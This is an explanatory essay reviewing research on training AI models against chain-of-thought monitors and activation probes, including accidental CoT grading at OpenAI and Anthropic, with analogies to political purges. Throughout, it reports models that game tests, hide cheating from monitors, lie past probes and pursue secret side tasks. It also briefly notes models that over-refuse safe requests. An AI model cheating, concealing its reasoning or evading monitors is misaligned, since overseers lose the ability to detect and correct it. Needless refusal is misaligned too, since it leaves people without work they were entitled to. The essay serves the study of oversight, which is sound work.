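Whether a purge works more like discarding a model or training it depends partly on whether officials know the test in advance. A sudden purge that removes everyone it flags is mostly discarding. Japan's yearly order to tread on a Christian image was closer to training, because people knew the test was coming. New recruits can also learn about a known test, which puts a ruler's second attempt at a disadvantage that the developer MacDermott describes doesn't face.

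### The rule against training on a detector

Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read newsletter on AI, gave the case against training on a detector its best-known name in *The Most Forbidden Technique* (2025). He argues that when developers use a technique to examine how an AI produces its output, they should train only on the output, never on the method behind it or on what the technique reveals. Developers need the technique to find out whether a model is misbehaving, and if they train on it, he warns, "You will rapidly lose your ability to know what is going on".

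After an experiment published in March 2025, Baker, Huizinga and colleagues at OpenAI recommended against putting strong training pressure on a model's chain of thought. In response, Mowshowitz applied the idea more widely, to any use of a detector's findings that changes a model. For example, if developers repair only the loopholes that a monitor reveals, they may push the model towards those it misses. The OpenAI researchers also raised this possibility but had found no evidence of it. On Mowshowitz's view, even discarding a model makes the detector somewhat less useful, though MacDermott's argument suggests that this loss is much smaller.

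*Output Supervision Can Obfuscate the Chain of Thought* reports that even training only on outputs can teach a model to hide misconduct in its chain of thought. A model that learns to write safe-looking answers may start writing safe-looking reasoning as well. Safe-looking reasoning can also make a well-rewarded answer more likely, because the answer follows from the reasoning, so training reinforces both.

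Companies that accept the rule can also break it by mistake. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* describes technical errors that exposed the chains of thought of Claude Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 to the training signal. Anthropic had earlier exposed Opus 4's chain of thought too, apparently because it had not decided how much it wanted to avoid doing so.

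Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher at Google DeepMind, argues in *It Is Reasonable To Research How To Use Model Internals In Training* that making this research taboo would be a mistake. All training rewards an imperfect stand-in for what developers want. By convention, developers may train on a model's behaviour but not on its chain of thought, and Nanda sees no fundamental reason why its internal activations should be off limits. Training on activations might help developers reward qualities they can't see in behaviour, such as whether a model acted well only because it detected that it was being observed.

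He also doubts that training will always find a way around a detector. Training tends to take the easiest route to a high reward, so fooling a detector only has to be harder than doing the task honestly. He worries more about developers who keep retraining a probe as the model changes, because this could eventually leave the model with nothing any probe can detect. If they instead train against a fixed probe, they may be able to build a new one afterwards that still works.

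In a comment on the post, Bronson Schoen replied that there is a good reason for the convention. Developers who train on behaviour can still check the chain of thought, and if that fails they can look at the activations. If they train on the activations and the misconduct seems to disappear, they have no deeper level to check. Nanda answered that a model's internals offer many kinds of evidence, so a method that fools one probe may not fool a different tool.

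*Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?* (2026) proposes a compromise in which developers train on some detectors and keep others only for testing. A held-out detector helps only if it doesn't share the blind spots of those used in training, and a commenter on the scheming post doubted that developers have enough independent detectors. Another commenter thought that training on a monitor's findings was still reasonable for misconduct that is frequent but does little harm each time, since seeing the same failure again teaches developers little.

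Schoen and Nanda also disagree about who should bear the burden of proof. Schoen expects AI companies to adopt any useful method until someone shows that it teaches models to hide misconduct, and thinks the companies should have to show that it doesn't. Nanda thinks outside researchers could easily run the tests, and said he would probably give the job to one of the junior researchers he supervises.

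## Training against monitors that read a model's reasoning

The warning against training on a model's chain of thought rests largely on one OpenAI study, *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation*, by Baker, Huizinga and colleagues. The study first showed how useful the chain of thought is for monitoring. It used GPT-4o, an older and weaker model, to monitor a more capable one as it trained on coding tasks, in which it had to change a body of code so that the code passed a set of tests. During training, the capable model learned two ways to pass the tests without doing the work, and both spread to nearly every task.

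A simple text search could find these tricks afterwards, so the researchers knew how many the monitor had missed. The monitor, GPT-4o, caught 95% of them when it read the model's chain of thought as well as its actions, but 60% when it read only the actions. Either way, about four fifths of its flags matched one of the two tricks. The obvious next step was to penalise the model whenever the monitor flagged it.

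### OpenAI's experiment

Baker and colleagues trained a less advanced model on similar tasks. They told it not to edit the tests but left it able to do so. They counted a solution as cheating if it passed every test as submitted but failed at least one after they undid the model's changes to the tests. This measure didn't depend on the monitor, but it is a lower bound on cheating because a model can also cheat without touching the tests.

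In training, one version of the model earned a reward for passing the tests. A second version earned the reward only if it passed the tests and GPT-4o did not flag its chain of thought.

| | Reward for passing the tests | Reward only if the monitor also stays quiet |
|---|---|---|
| Honest solutions | Fewer | More, throughout training |
| Cheating | Rises steadily | Lower, but still significant |
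| Share of cheating flagged, late in training | Almost all | Almost none |

The researchers published the cheating rates as charts, without figures in the text. OpenAI's *Detecting misbehavior in frontier reasoning models* (2025), a shorter account of the same experiment, says more bluntly that the penalty did not stop most of the misbehaviour.

The penalty led the second model to solve more problems honestly and cheat less than the first. But unflagged cheating, which had been rare in the first model, made up nearly all of the second model's cheating. A developer relying only on the monitor would have concluded that the first model was misbehaving and the second was not.

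An honest solution and an unflagged cheat earned the same reward. In the worked example of the reward formula, hidden lies stayed rare when they earned no more than honesty. Here, though, cheating still earned more reward on average, because honest attempts at a hard problem often fail and earn nothing, while editing a test nearly always works.

The penalty helped early in training but did harm later. Baker and colleagues compared it with a filter, which lets a model retry up to 32 times until the monitor accepts an answer. At first, the penalised model gave more honest solutions than the filtered one and cheated no more often. About a quarter of the way through training, cheating among the penalised model's accepted answers began to rise quickly, while the rate for the filtered model stayed low. "Light" pressure in this study therefore means training briefly with the penalty, not with a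 smaller one.

By the middle of training, the filtered model often used all 32 attempts without producing an answer the monitor would accept. That makes it a poor product, but the developer can see that something has gone wrong. The penalised model didn't give this warning, because it could always produce an acceptable answer.

A developer who knew when hidden cheating would begin to rise could stop training just before then and keep the benefits. Baker and colleagues could identify that point only because they had built tasks in which they could measure cheating directly. Nobody can do that on most real tasks, which is the main reason they advised leaving the chain of thought alone.

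OpenAI deliberately hid the model's actions from the monitor to isolate the effect of pressure on the chain of thought. A monitor that also read the code would have seen the edited test, and OpenAI acknowledges that cheating this simple could go unflagged only because the monitor couldn't see it. The experiment shows that a chain of thought can stop being informative, but not that a monitor with full access would have been fooled. Full access wouldn't guarantee detection either, since GPT-4o missed 40% of instances of the two earlier tricks when it saw only the actions.

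The cheating was also simple enough that the model could do it without planning it in writing. Baker and colleagues think complicated hacks would be harder to carry out while keeping them out of the chain of thought, though they expect models to get better at this as they improve.

### One score, many outcomes

Zhou and Tao (2026), in *A Near-Zero Monitor Readout Is Not Evidence of Behavioral Control*, found that the same penalty can work in one run and fail in another. They trained Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from Meta, to write short Python programs. The model could see one test for each problem, and the researchers hid the others. They counted an answer as cheating if it passed the visible test but failed a hidden one.

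Their penalty depended on how early in its reasoning the model had settled on its final answer, because the usual way of cheating in these tasks needed almost no reasoning. They ran two versions of the penalty three times each, changing only the random seed. The typical score at the end was zero, the best possible, in all six runs, but cheating rates were 16%, 88% and 94% with one version and 9%, 13% and 93% with the other.

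With the second version, the run that cheated most even had the lowest average score, so a developer who chose the lowest-scoring of the three models would have picked the worst one.

The three better runs are evidence that penalties can help. Between 30% and 42% of their answers were honest and correct, whereas a single run with no penalty produced 98% cheating and no honest solutions. But Zhou and Tao stopped every run after 120 steps, and cheating took over in three of them, between steps 40 and 96. Cheating might also have taken over in the better runs if they had continued. All six runs also used a very weak KL penalty, a setting where earlier work had found cheating to be common.

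In the reward formula, a stronger KL penalty keeps undetected lies rare. Two runs at the UK's AI Security Institute suggest that it may also make a model's reasoning a less reliable guide to what the model does. Golechha, Black and Bloom told models about loopholes in a set of coding tasks and asked them not to exploit the loopholes, but reinforcement learning taught the models to do so anyway. The model they trained with a KL penalty cheated while its reasoning described something else, whereas the one they trained without the penalty cheated and its reasoning matched what it did. One possible explanation is that the KL penalty held the reasoning close to that of the original model, which didn't usually discuss cheating. Two runs can't establish that explanation, but they are a reason not to assume that a KL penalty keeps the chain of thought faithful.

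### Penalising only the answer

A developer might hope to avoid this by penalising only a model's final answer, not its reasoning. The ICLR 2026 conference paper *Output Supervision Can Obfuscate the Chain of Thought* tested that approach in three settings, with ten runs for each result. In each setting, the researchers penalised something in the answer, then applied the same check to the chain of thought without using the outcome in training.

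In one setting, researchers randomised the answer to a puzzle, so a model could reliably get it right only by reading it from the program that checked the answers. They penalised final answers that mentioned the program. The model still got nearly every puzzle right, but its chain of thought mentioned the program less often. In another setting, the correct answers to a quiz were random and a hint revealed them. Penalising mentions of the hint in the final answer also made the model mention it much less in its reasoning, although the model still used the hint.

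The third setting is weaker evidence. The researchers penalised a model for writing out an intermediate step in its answer to a maths problem, and the step disappeared from its reasoning too. One reader objected that writing the step was itself the unwanted behaviour, so a model that no longer wrote it had stopped misbehaving. The researchers agreed. The result shows that a penalty on answers can change how a model reasons, but not that it can lead a model to hide misconduct.

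Training on answers can change a model's reasoning in two ways, and the paper proposes a remedy for each. Parametric spillover happens because the same weights produce both the reasoning and the answer, so the researchers have one model write the reasoning and a separate model write the answer. Conditional spillover happens because training rewards reasoning for the answer it leads to, so they remove from each training update the part that rewards the reasoning for how innocent the answer looks.

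Together, the two remedies completely reversed the effect in the puzzle setting and mostly reversed it in the maths setting, with little or no loss of reward. In the quiz, the combination kept the model's reasoning about as open as it was without a penalty, but its reward fell almost to zero. Each remedy alone also preserved openness in the quiz and lowered the reward. A developer would probably not accept a fix that stops the model learning the task.

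### Carrying the habit to new tasks

Mitrani Hadida and colleagues, whose 2026 study Zhou and Tao cite, tested whether a model that learns to leave its cheating out of its reasoning on some tasks will do the same on others. They trained two small models, Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B, on multiple-choice questions that came with leaked information, such as a grader's scores. They told the models to ignore the leak but rewarded them for choosing the answer it favoured. They also penalised the models for revealing that they had used the leak. In some runs the penalty applied to the chain of thought, and in others only to a summary written after it.

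The researchers used four kinds of task, each time training models on three and testing them on the fourth. They also tested the models on medical questions in which a user held a false belief and agreeing with it could cause harm.

On the training tasks, models penalised for their reasoning cheated at close to the maximum rate, and a monitor flagged almost none of the cheating. In the published examples, they also cheated on the untrained tasks and the medical questions, again with almost no flags. Models penalised only for their summaries showed the same pattern, so their reasoning on medical questions changed after training that included no medical questions and no penalty on reasoning.

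The study's main finding is about what the monitor missed. The high rate of cheating means little because the training rewarded it. The researchers chose the published graphs as the clearest examples from four runs, so the study shows that the habit can carry over but not how often it does. When they removed the special formatting that had marked the leaked information, the effect persisted in the larger model on two of the four held-out tasks.

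The tasks also make concealment easy. A model can choose the leaked answer without writing any reasoning, so it can leave the leak out of its chain of thought and still use it. Earlier research found that models conceal less when they need written reasoning to misbehave, so the result may not extend to misconduct that takes planning.

### Unflagged cheating without any penalty

Unflagged cheating can also arise without penalties. In *Reward Misspecification Degrades Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, Yan and Hewitt (2026) rewarded three models of up to 120 billion parameters for the wrong behaviour, with no monitor and no penalty for anything the models wrote about cheating. In one task, they asked for an answer within a word limit but rewarded answers that exceeded it. In another, they asked the model to compare two responses that people had rated equally and rewarded it for favouring the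 one from Google's Gemini. In a third, they asked for working code but rewarded code that passed only some of the tests.

By the end of training, the models showed the wrongly rewarded behavior 87% of the time on average, compared with 5% for correctly rewarded models. A monitor reading the chain of thought flagged only 18% of these cases. A more capable monitor did only slightly better than a weaker one, and no better on the comparison task. Anwar, Bakker and colleagues also found that obfuscation can arise without any pressure on the chain of thought (*Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory*, 2026).

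This seems to conflict with OpenAI's experiment, in which the monitor caught almost all the cheating by the unpenalised model. The tasks may explain the difference. To edit a test, a model has to find the right file and decide what to change, and it tends to plan such steps in writing, but it can exceed a word limit without planning to. Yan and Hewitt found that training changed what their models produced, but the models mostly kept reasoning about the instructions they had received.

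It is also doubtful whether this counts as obfuscation, since Yan and Hewitt's monitor may never have been able to catch much of the misconduct. These models are more like officials who break a rule without thinking about it than officials who feign loyalty. A developer who relies on the monitor faces the same danger either way.

If up to four fifths of cheating can go unflagged without any penalty, a low flag rate after training against a monitor may not be due to the penalty. Baker and colleagues had an unpenalised model to compare with, but AI companies that accidentally expose a model's reasoning to the training signal usually don't.

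### Accidental grading at OpenAI

In May 2026, OpenAI disclosed that it had broken its own rule against letting training rewards depend on a model's chain of thought. It found the violations by scanning earlier training runs with a system it had built to detect them. In part of the training for several released models, the AI graders that scored the model's work could read its reasoning. For GPT-5.4 Thinking, one of these models, the affected grader scored 1.5% of its attempts.

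Staff at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, reviewed a draft of OpenAI's analysis. *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"* gives two main reasons why OpenAI thought the damage was small. Giving graders access to the reasoning had no easily measured effect on their scores, and the models' monitorability score stayed fairly constant through the affected stages of training. OpenAI repeated the training for GPT-5.4 Instant and found no effect on the monitorability score, but did not repeat the training for GPT-5.4 Thinking.

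The monitorability score from *Monitoring Monitorability* multiplies a monitor's true positive rate by the share of innocent cases it leaves alone. A monitor that flags 90% of misconduct and 10% of innocent behaviour scores 0.9 × 0.9, or 0.81. The score would show a general loss of openness, but not necessarily that a model had stopped mentioning one rare and alarming thing.

Redwood's main reservation is based on that gap. Redwood imagines that GPT-5.4 Thinking mentioned a desire for power in 0.1% of the affected attempts, and that the grader penalized it only in those cases. That would be about 15 in every million attempts (the review gives ten times that, apparently because of a multiplication error). Over a long training run, the model could learn to leave such goals out of its reasoning without changing either of OpenAI's measurements. OpenAI staff told Redwood they thought this was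 unlikely but could not share their reasons.

OpenAI's check on the graders was also too coarse to rule out a small effect. OpenAI found that a grader that saw the reasoning and one that didn't agreed about as often as two graders that didn't see it and had slightly different instructions. Redwood points out that the latter two might disagree 3% of the time, in which case the check could not detect an effect on 1% of scores.

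Even a 1% effect on 1.5% of attempts can amount to a lot of training, because frontier runs are enormous. Redwood guesses that the whole run came to ten trillion tokens (the short chunks of text that models process), which would make the affected part 1.5 billion tokens. Redwood thinks that may be more than almost any published experiment has used to study how quickly training damages a chain of thought. OpenAI knows the real figure but treats it as a trade secret.

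OpenAI addressed the question of scale by deliberately grading the reasoning in several smaller experiments. All but one affected more samples than the accident had in any released model, and the properties OpenAI measured did not change much. Redwood finds this compelling for those properties, such as how confident the reasoning sounds. It doubts that the result applies to rare admissions of bad motives, which might respond to training at a different speed.

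The review concludes that OpenAI's evidence removed about 80% of the extra concern the news would otherwise have caused about deploying these models. It estimates a chance of perhaps 3% that the accident taught them to suppress mentions of power-seeking goals, or something similarly worrying. Even then, the model's reasoning would probably reveal an attempt to do something harmful, but developers would lose early evidence of its goals.

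These judgements depend on trusting OpenAI. Redwood says the post looks very reasonable to readers who give the company the benefit of the doubt, but "absolutely not convincing" to those who suspect it of reporting selectively.

### Accidental grading at Anthropic

A month earlier, Anthropic had reported a larger accident. During the training of Claude Mythos Preview, a technical error gave the code that calculated rewards access to the model's chain of thought in about 8% of reinforcement learning episodes. The affected episodes involved office work, operating a computer through its screen, and a small set of science and engineering problems. The same error had exposed the reasoning of Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. Anthropic said it did not know whether the error had significantly changed how Mythos Preview reasons.

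One test does show a change: SHADE-Arena, in which a model tries to complete a secret side task without a monitor noticing. Among attempts with long chains of thought, earlier Claude models succeeded about 0% of the time and Mythos Preview about 3.8%. But Mythos Preview was also much more capable, and Anthropic had no version trained without the error to compare it with. Anthropic had also started its training on transcripts from earlier Claude models, in a chain going back to some that had an incentive to keep harmful content out of their reasoning. The error, the greater capability, or the transcripts could explain the increase.

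Redwood Research argued that the error would have been easy to find. If 8% of episodes are faulty, someone who inspects 100 at random has about a 1 in 4,000 chance of seeing no faulty ones. An earlier, separate error in the training of Opus 4.6 had affected fewer than 0.01% of episodes, so the same inspection would have had at most a 1% chance of finding it.

Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood makes an informed guess that Claude models put less of their reasoning into words than OpenAI's do, and that Anthropic's training is largely responsible. He puts more weight on spillover from training on answers than on the accidents, because Claude models don't separate thinking from answering very sharply and sometimes reason in the answer itself.

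The same article praised OpenAI for apparently keeping its models' reasoning free of such pressure. Within weeks, OpenAI disclosed that it had made the same kind of mistake. If specialists who follow these companies closely could not tell this from the models' behaviour, the mistake's effects were either small or hard to see from outside.

### How much pressure matters

In another test in its report, Anthropic took transcripts of cheating that its training monitor reliably caught and had Mythos Preview rewrite them to be less noticeable. With one attempt, detection rates fell by 1% to 60%, but the monitor still flagged every kind of cheating often enough for Anthropic to rate it a severe issue. With up to 50 attempts and the monitor's explanations to learn from, about 40% of the kinds of cheating fell below that level. Anthropic considers the second test unrealistically harsh because it does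 not train against this monitor. But the test is a fair indication of what might happen if it did, since training against a monitor also consists of many attempts with feedback.

Repetition therefore seems to matter a lot, as it did in OpenAI's experiment, where the penalty helped for about the first quarter of training and did harm afterwards. But the share of training that a penalty applies to is a poor guide to the danger, because even a tiny share of a very large run can involve more text than an entire academic experiment.

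The behavior that the rest of the reward encourages may matter as much. Zhou and Tao cite work by Kaufmann and colleagues on whether the reward for reasoning conflicts with the reward for results. When the two conflict, so that a model gets the most reward by cheating without discussing it, training can remove the discussion and leave the cheating. Every experiment here in which hidden cheating became common either had that conflict or directly rewarded cheating. The graders in the production accidents also read the reasoning, but nobody outside the companies knows how often they rewarded a model for cheating and penalized it for saying so.

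Penalizing a model's reasoning on every attempt, for a long time, while cheating still earns reward, can leave the monitor unable to detect the model's cheating, although Zhou and Tao's runs show that this doesn't always happen. Brief or accidental exposure has caused no damage in tests so far, but those tests would miss some of the most worrying kinds. No one has established how much exposure it takes for a penalty to do more harm than good, and the amount probably differs from task to task. Fixing the faulty test removes the reason to cheat as well as the reason to hide it, which no penalty on the chain of thought can do.

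## Training against detectors that read a model's internal state

A developer who can't safely train on what a model writes might use a probe to train on its activations instead. A model can leave a sentence out of its chain of thought and still cheat, as the model in OpenAI's experiment did. Traces in the activations may be harder to remove, because the model has to represent any fact it uses to choose its answer somewhere in them. A probe also works on models that answer without writing out their reasoning.

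Bottman and Oblomkov (2026), in *Honesty Is a Race*, found some support for this idea. They gave a small model logic puzzles that asked whether a conclusion follows from some facts and rules. "Yes" earned a fixed reward even without a proof. "No" earned a different reward, but only if the model also listed everything that does follow and a program accepted the list. The model's lists were valid 77% of the time, so an honest "no" earned more on average only if its reward was at least 1.3 times the fixed one. When the ratio was well below that, training taught the model to bluff, answering "yes" to most puzzles whose true answer was "no". A probe fitted before training could still read the right answer from the model's activations. But training didn't penalise the model for what the probe found, so it created no incentive to hide the answer from the probe.

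Once a probe affects the reward, its simplicity becomes a weakness. A linear probe multiplies each activation by a fixed weight, adds up the results and compares the total with a threshold. A model can lower that total while keeping the same information in a combination of activations that the probe ignores. *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (Wong, Engels and Nanda, 2026) calls this representation evasion and distinguishes it from semantic evasion, in which a model finds answers that the probe already misjudges. Researchers who set out to defeat probes have shown that models can evade them.

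Probes can also go out of date when the model isn't being trained against them. In *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* (2026), a fixed probe's score fell from 0.864 to 0.714 during ordinary training on a coding reward. The score of a probe refitted at each stage fell only to 0.792.

### The lie-detector experiment

In *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion*, Chris Cundy and Adam Gleave of FAR.AI studied when training with a probe makes a model honest and when it makes the model evasive. The rewards in the worked example of the reward formula come from this paper. Cundy and Gleave used several AI models to write 65,000 examples, each with background for an AI assistant, a user's question, a truthful reply and a deceptive reply that the background directly contradicts. In one example, an entertainment app has mistakenly recommended unsuitable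 content to children, and the company's finance chief asks whether anything unusual has happened. The truthful reply describes the mistake, and the deceptive one says the system has been working normally.

The researchers used 5% of the examples to train a probe on the activations of Llama 3.1 8B. They then simulated labellers choosing between the two replies in each remaining pair. When the labellers didn't notice a lie, they preferred it to the truth 73% of the time. When the probe flagged a lie, a more careful and expensive labeller reviewed it and usually chose the truth. This imitates a company that can afford to check only some replies carefully. The researchers could vary the share of lies the probe caught by moving its threshold.

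They trained models on these choices in two ways. For GRPO, they first used the labellers' choices to train a reward model, which predicts how well a reply will score. The model in training then wrote eight replies to each question, and training favoured the higher-scoring ones. The other method, direct preference optimisation (DPO), makes the chosen reply in each fixed pair more likely and the rejected one less likely, without generating new replies.

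| | GRPO | DPO |
|---|---|---|
| Learns from | The model's own attempts | A fixed set of replies |
| Probe catches over 90% of lies | Few lies | Few lies |
| Probe catches fewer than roughly 70–75% | Over 85% of replies are lies | Lies increase gradually, but stay under 25% at realistic detection rates |
| Weaker KL penalty | Many more lies if the probe catches about 70%, little change if it catches about 90% | Little change |

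A separate AI judge, not the probe, decided which replies were lies.

### Why accuracy, exploration and the KL penalty mattered

The GRPO models earned 2 for an undetected lie, −1 for a detected one and 1 for telling the truth. A model that lied without knowing which lies the probe would miss would earn 2 − 3*t* on average, where *t* is the share of lies the probe caught. That beats telling the truth only if the probe catches less than a third of lies. At a detection rate of 70%, such a model would average −0.1 per lie, compared with 1 for the truth. The models that lied at that detection rate had evidently learned which lies the probe would miss, and nearly all of their lies went undetected.

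They learned this from the reward model, which had to learn the probe's blind spots from examples of lies the probe missed. Out of 60,000 lies, a probe that catches 70% leaves 18,000 such examples, while one that catches 90% leaves 6,000, which makes its blind spots harder to learn. In one version of the experiment, the reward model recognised about 55% of undetected lies when the probe caught 70% of all lies, but only 35% when the probe caught 88%. Over the same range, lying fell from about 90% of replies to about 25%. Cundy and Gleave doubt that the reward model's accuracy alone could explain such a large drop. This version used a more powerful reward model than the main experiment and needed a better probe to produce honesty.

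GRPO also gives a model many chances to find a lie that works, then makes that lie more common. DPO shows it one fixed pair of responses per question, from which it can learn that people sometimes prefer lies, but little about which lies they prefer. According to the paper, a model that lied as often as the labellers preferred lies would lie 5% of the time with a perfect probe and 73% of the time with none. The DPO models came much closer to this gradual pattern than the GRPO models, which switched abruptly from honesty to lying. Exploration plausibly explains the difference, but the comparison doesn't isolate its effect, because the two methods also calculate their updates differently.

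A strong KL penalty kept the GRPO model honest even when the probe caught only about 70% of lies. When the researchers cut the penalty to less than half its usual strength, about 90% of replies were undetected lies. The penalty had kept the model mostly honest by holding it close to a reference model that rarely lied. With a dishonest reference, the penalty would presumably preserve dishonesty instead. At the weakest setting, every reply followed the same template, which opened with a note about responding with caution, so anyone who read a few replies would have noticed that something was wrong.

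### Lies that passed but still looked suspicious

The evasive models' lies still differed from honest replies in their probe scores. Cundy and Gleave examined replies to 100 questions from a GRPO model trained with a probe that caught 57% of lies. Of these replies, 93% were lies. Almost all scored below the probe's threshold, but many scored well above typical honest replies. Training had rewarded the model for getting below the threshold and gave no extra reward for going further.

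A developer could catch many of these lies by lowering the threshold, but this would also cause more false alarms. Lowering the threshold would work less well on a DPO model trained with a probe that caught 82% of lies. That model's replies also had high scores, but 85% of them were truthful, so most of the extra alarms would be false.

The probe read the original model's activations on each reply, not those of the model in training. The trained model could therefore evade the probe only by choosing different words, not by changing its own activations. The experiment shows how semantic evasion arises but provides little evidence about representation evasion.

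False alarms can also do harm during training. In one variant, the researchers skipped the expensive review and penalised every reply that the probe flagged, including honest ones. Most replies were again honest when the probe caught 80–90% of lies. But at about 95%, where it also flagged more honest replies, one model lied much more often. Cundy and Gleave suggest that the false alarms helped the reward model learn what the probe responds to. This result is preliminary and depends heavily on one model.

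### How far the result extends

The thresholds come from one dataset, in which every lie contradicts a fact in the prompt. Cundy and Gleave expect the same three factors to matter elsewhere, but at different detection rates. Their simulated labellers reward lies by design. They also ignore how useful a reply is, so the experiment can't show whether honesty would make the model less able to help. The probe was also trained on the same kind of examples it was later used on, which made its task easier than catching unfamiliar lies.

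Meta had already trained Llama to be honest, but the original model still lied in about 22% of its replies to these prompts, often because the background described outsiders forcing it to lie or because the lie was trivial. A model with a stronger tendency to lie might respond differently to the same training.

Tests on models with one, three and eight billion parameters showed no clear trend with size. Larger models seem easier to probe. The probe scored 0.981 on the smallest model and 0.995 on one with 70 billion parameters, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is guessing. But larger models probably learn from fewer examples, so they may find a good probe's few blind spots. Developers of reasoning models are also using increasingly weak KL penalties, so the strong penalty that kept Llama honest may be impractical for those models.

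### Rewards read from a frozen copy

In *Features as Rewards*, Prasad, Watts and colleagues (2026) used probes to reduce hallucination, in which a model states falsehoods as fact. The probes read a frozen copy of the model, Google's Gemma 3 12B, so training could not defeat them by changing the model's own activations. One set flagged doubtful claims. Another scored the model's attempts to retract or correct them, and those scores became part of its reward.

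The full system hallucinated 58% less than the original model. Only 10 percentage points of that came from the model itself becoming more accurate. The rest came from adding its corrections to the text, with the probes still running to identify passages to check. Prasad and colleagues checked for hidden failure in several ways. Google's Gemini, with web search, graded the claims. Without the added corrections, the trained model made about 63 checkable claims per answer, the same as before, so it hadn't just become vaguer. The probes that scored corrections worked about as well on the trained model's activations as on the original's. However, Gemini had also labelled the probes' training data, so the model could have learned to repeat Gemini's mistakes without Gemini's grading revealing it.

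The method is attractive partly because it is cheap. The researchers spent about $3,800 calculating rewards over 300 training steps, and estimated that using Gemini instead would have cost about $344,000.

### When the honest route also pays

Researchers at Goodfire, the company behind that study, later produced a much larger change in the model itself. In *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations*, Fel, Kowal and colleagues (2026) trained a model on an arithmetic game in which it had to combine numbers to reach a target. It could see only a range containing the target, and the instructions prohibited opening a file that contained the answer. Without any penalty, training raised the rate of peeking at the file from about 15% to 100% within ten updates, and honest solutions disappeared.

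When the researchers subtracted a probe's score from the reward, peeking almost stopped and honest solutions rose to 96–98%. They measured both by recording whether the model opened the file, so they would still have caught a model that had only learned to fool the probe. A penalty based on a random direction in the activations had no effect. The improvement carried over to chess puzzles with a forbidden answer file, although the models had never trained on chess. The penalised models peeked in at most 0.4% of games, compared with 30% for the original model and 99% for the model trained without a penalty.

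The effect on the probe depended on how training used it. When the probe's score only reduced the reward, the probe could still tell forbidden actions from permitted ones with 87–90% accuracy at the end of training. When the algorithm could also adjust the activations directly to lower the score, accuracy fell from 98% to 57%, close to guessing. The model had nonetheless stopped peeking, so a probe's failure doesn't prove hidden misconduct. A newly fitted probe was 97–98% accurate in every case, which shows that the model still represented the difference but the original probe was reading the wrong part of its activations.

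Fel and colleagues also used a model's internal state to control sycophancy, the tendency to agree with users when they are wrong. Ordinary DPO training had made the model OLMo 3 more sycophantic, although fewer than 1% of the training replies looked sycophantic to an AI judge. Filtering the data barely helped. Penalising the model for relying on its internal signal of sycophancy kept the rate of sycophancy near its level before DPO and preserved the skills the model gained from training. The researchers checked the rate by telling the model that its answers were wrong and counting how often it backed down.

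### Fixed probes and updated probes

Training that directly adjusts a model's activations to satisfy a probe can fail to reduce misconduct if the probe never changes. In *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability*, Libon and colleagues (2026) used this method to try to stop models from answering harmful requests. With a fixed probe, the models soon satisfied it completely but kept giving harmful answers. When the researchers updated the probe after every training step, harmful answers fell sharply.

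Training against updated probes also made the reasoning model Qwen3-14B more honest without reducing its general ability. On MASK, a test of whether a model contradicts its own stated beliefs under pressure, its honesty score rose from 0.47 to between 0.63 and 0.75, depending on the type of probe. When asked for an article proving that *Tyrannosaurus rex* never existed, the original model wrote one, but the trained model objected that the animal was real.

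After training, Libon and colleagues fitted new probes, which distinguished honest from dishonest text about as well as probes had before training. This is some evidence against the idea that repeatedly retraining a probe makes a model's dishonesty undetectable to any probe. But the main test of the new probes used prepared examples, so it doesn't show that they would catch the lies the trained model still told.

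Unwanted answers can also satisfy a probe. The models trained against harmfulness rarely refused a request. When asked how to make a bomb, one model said that a "bomb" is a delicious dish and gave a recipe for chicken fajitas. Others often produced garbled text. Fel and colleagues reduced harmful answers further with a reward read from a frozen copy of the model, but their models refused 14–20% of safe requests, and with longer training they drifted into moralising or repeated refusals.

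### When penalties failed

Wong and colleagues had less success with a small model, Qwen3-4B, on medium and hard programming problems. The model could cheat by replacing the function that ran the tests. The researchers penalised answers that a probe flagged and repeated the training ten times, with the problems in a different order each time. Most runs still ended in cheating, as they did when another AI model judged the answers instead of the probe. The researchers could identify every use of the loophole directly, so their count did not depend on either monitor.

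The runs with a probe began with semantic evasion. The model's activations did not shift away from what the probe detected until cheating had become common. They then shifted even though the probe affected only the reward, an arrangement that had left the probe mostly intact in Goodfire's arithmetic game.

A monitor's accuracy before training poorly predicted how well it worked. Wong and colleagues made artificial monitors that gave the wrong verdict at random 10% or 30% of the time. These worked as well as or better than real monitors that were at least as accurate at the start, because random errors gave the model no pattern to exploit.

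The difficulty of the problems may explain much of the difference from Goodfire's result. A model could get full marks honestly in the arithmetic game, because the target was always the lowest number in the range. Qwen3-4B could solve only about 20% of its programming problems at the start, so it had much more to gain from cheating. On an easier set, where it started at 49%, only 60% of runs without a monitor ended in cheating, compared with all of them on the hard set. The two studies also used different models and probes, so difficulty probably isn't the whole explanation.

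Wong and colleagues then redesigned the training. They made the probe more sensitive, replaced some hard problems with easier ones, and discarded the answers it flagged instead of penalising them. On medical questions, where the model earned partial credit for agreeing with a patient's wrong guess, these changes cut such agreement to the level of a model trained without the loophole. On short biographies, where the model scored higher by inventing facts, the probe still helped little. It had caught 68% of the bad cases in its own training data but only about 30% of those that emerged during the model's training. A capable AI judge that read the text eliminated the problem, so a probe is not always harder to fool than a judge that reads the output.

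### The three factors in a purge

Nobody has tested whether accuracy, exploration or ties to earlier conduct matter with officials, but each suggests a question about purges. A ruler needs to know how many disloyal officials his loyalty signal misses and whether it misses them at random. Officials can learn whom to imitate if the signal always passes confident speakers, but they learn nothing useful if it misses one in ten by chance. Punishing innocent people can also reveal the test, as when Mao's party punished well-meaning critics and so showed disloyal people what to avoid.

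Officials have far fewer chances to experiment than a model does. In GRPO training, a model can try eight replies, lose a little reward on the bad ones and repeat this thousands of times. An official who misjudges a joke about the ruler may not get another chance. He learns mostly by watching who is promoted and who is punished, which is closer to learning from a fixed set of replies, as in DPO. He can see that flattery is rewarded without discovering how much disloyalty would go unpunished. Frequent checks with mild penalties allow more practice. By this reasoning, a yearly interview that ends at worst in a reprimand might produce more skilful liars than a rare purge that ends in prison, even though the purge frightens people more.

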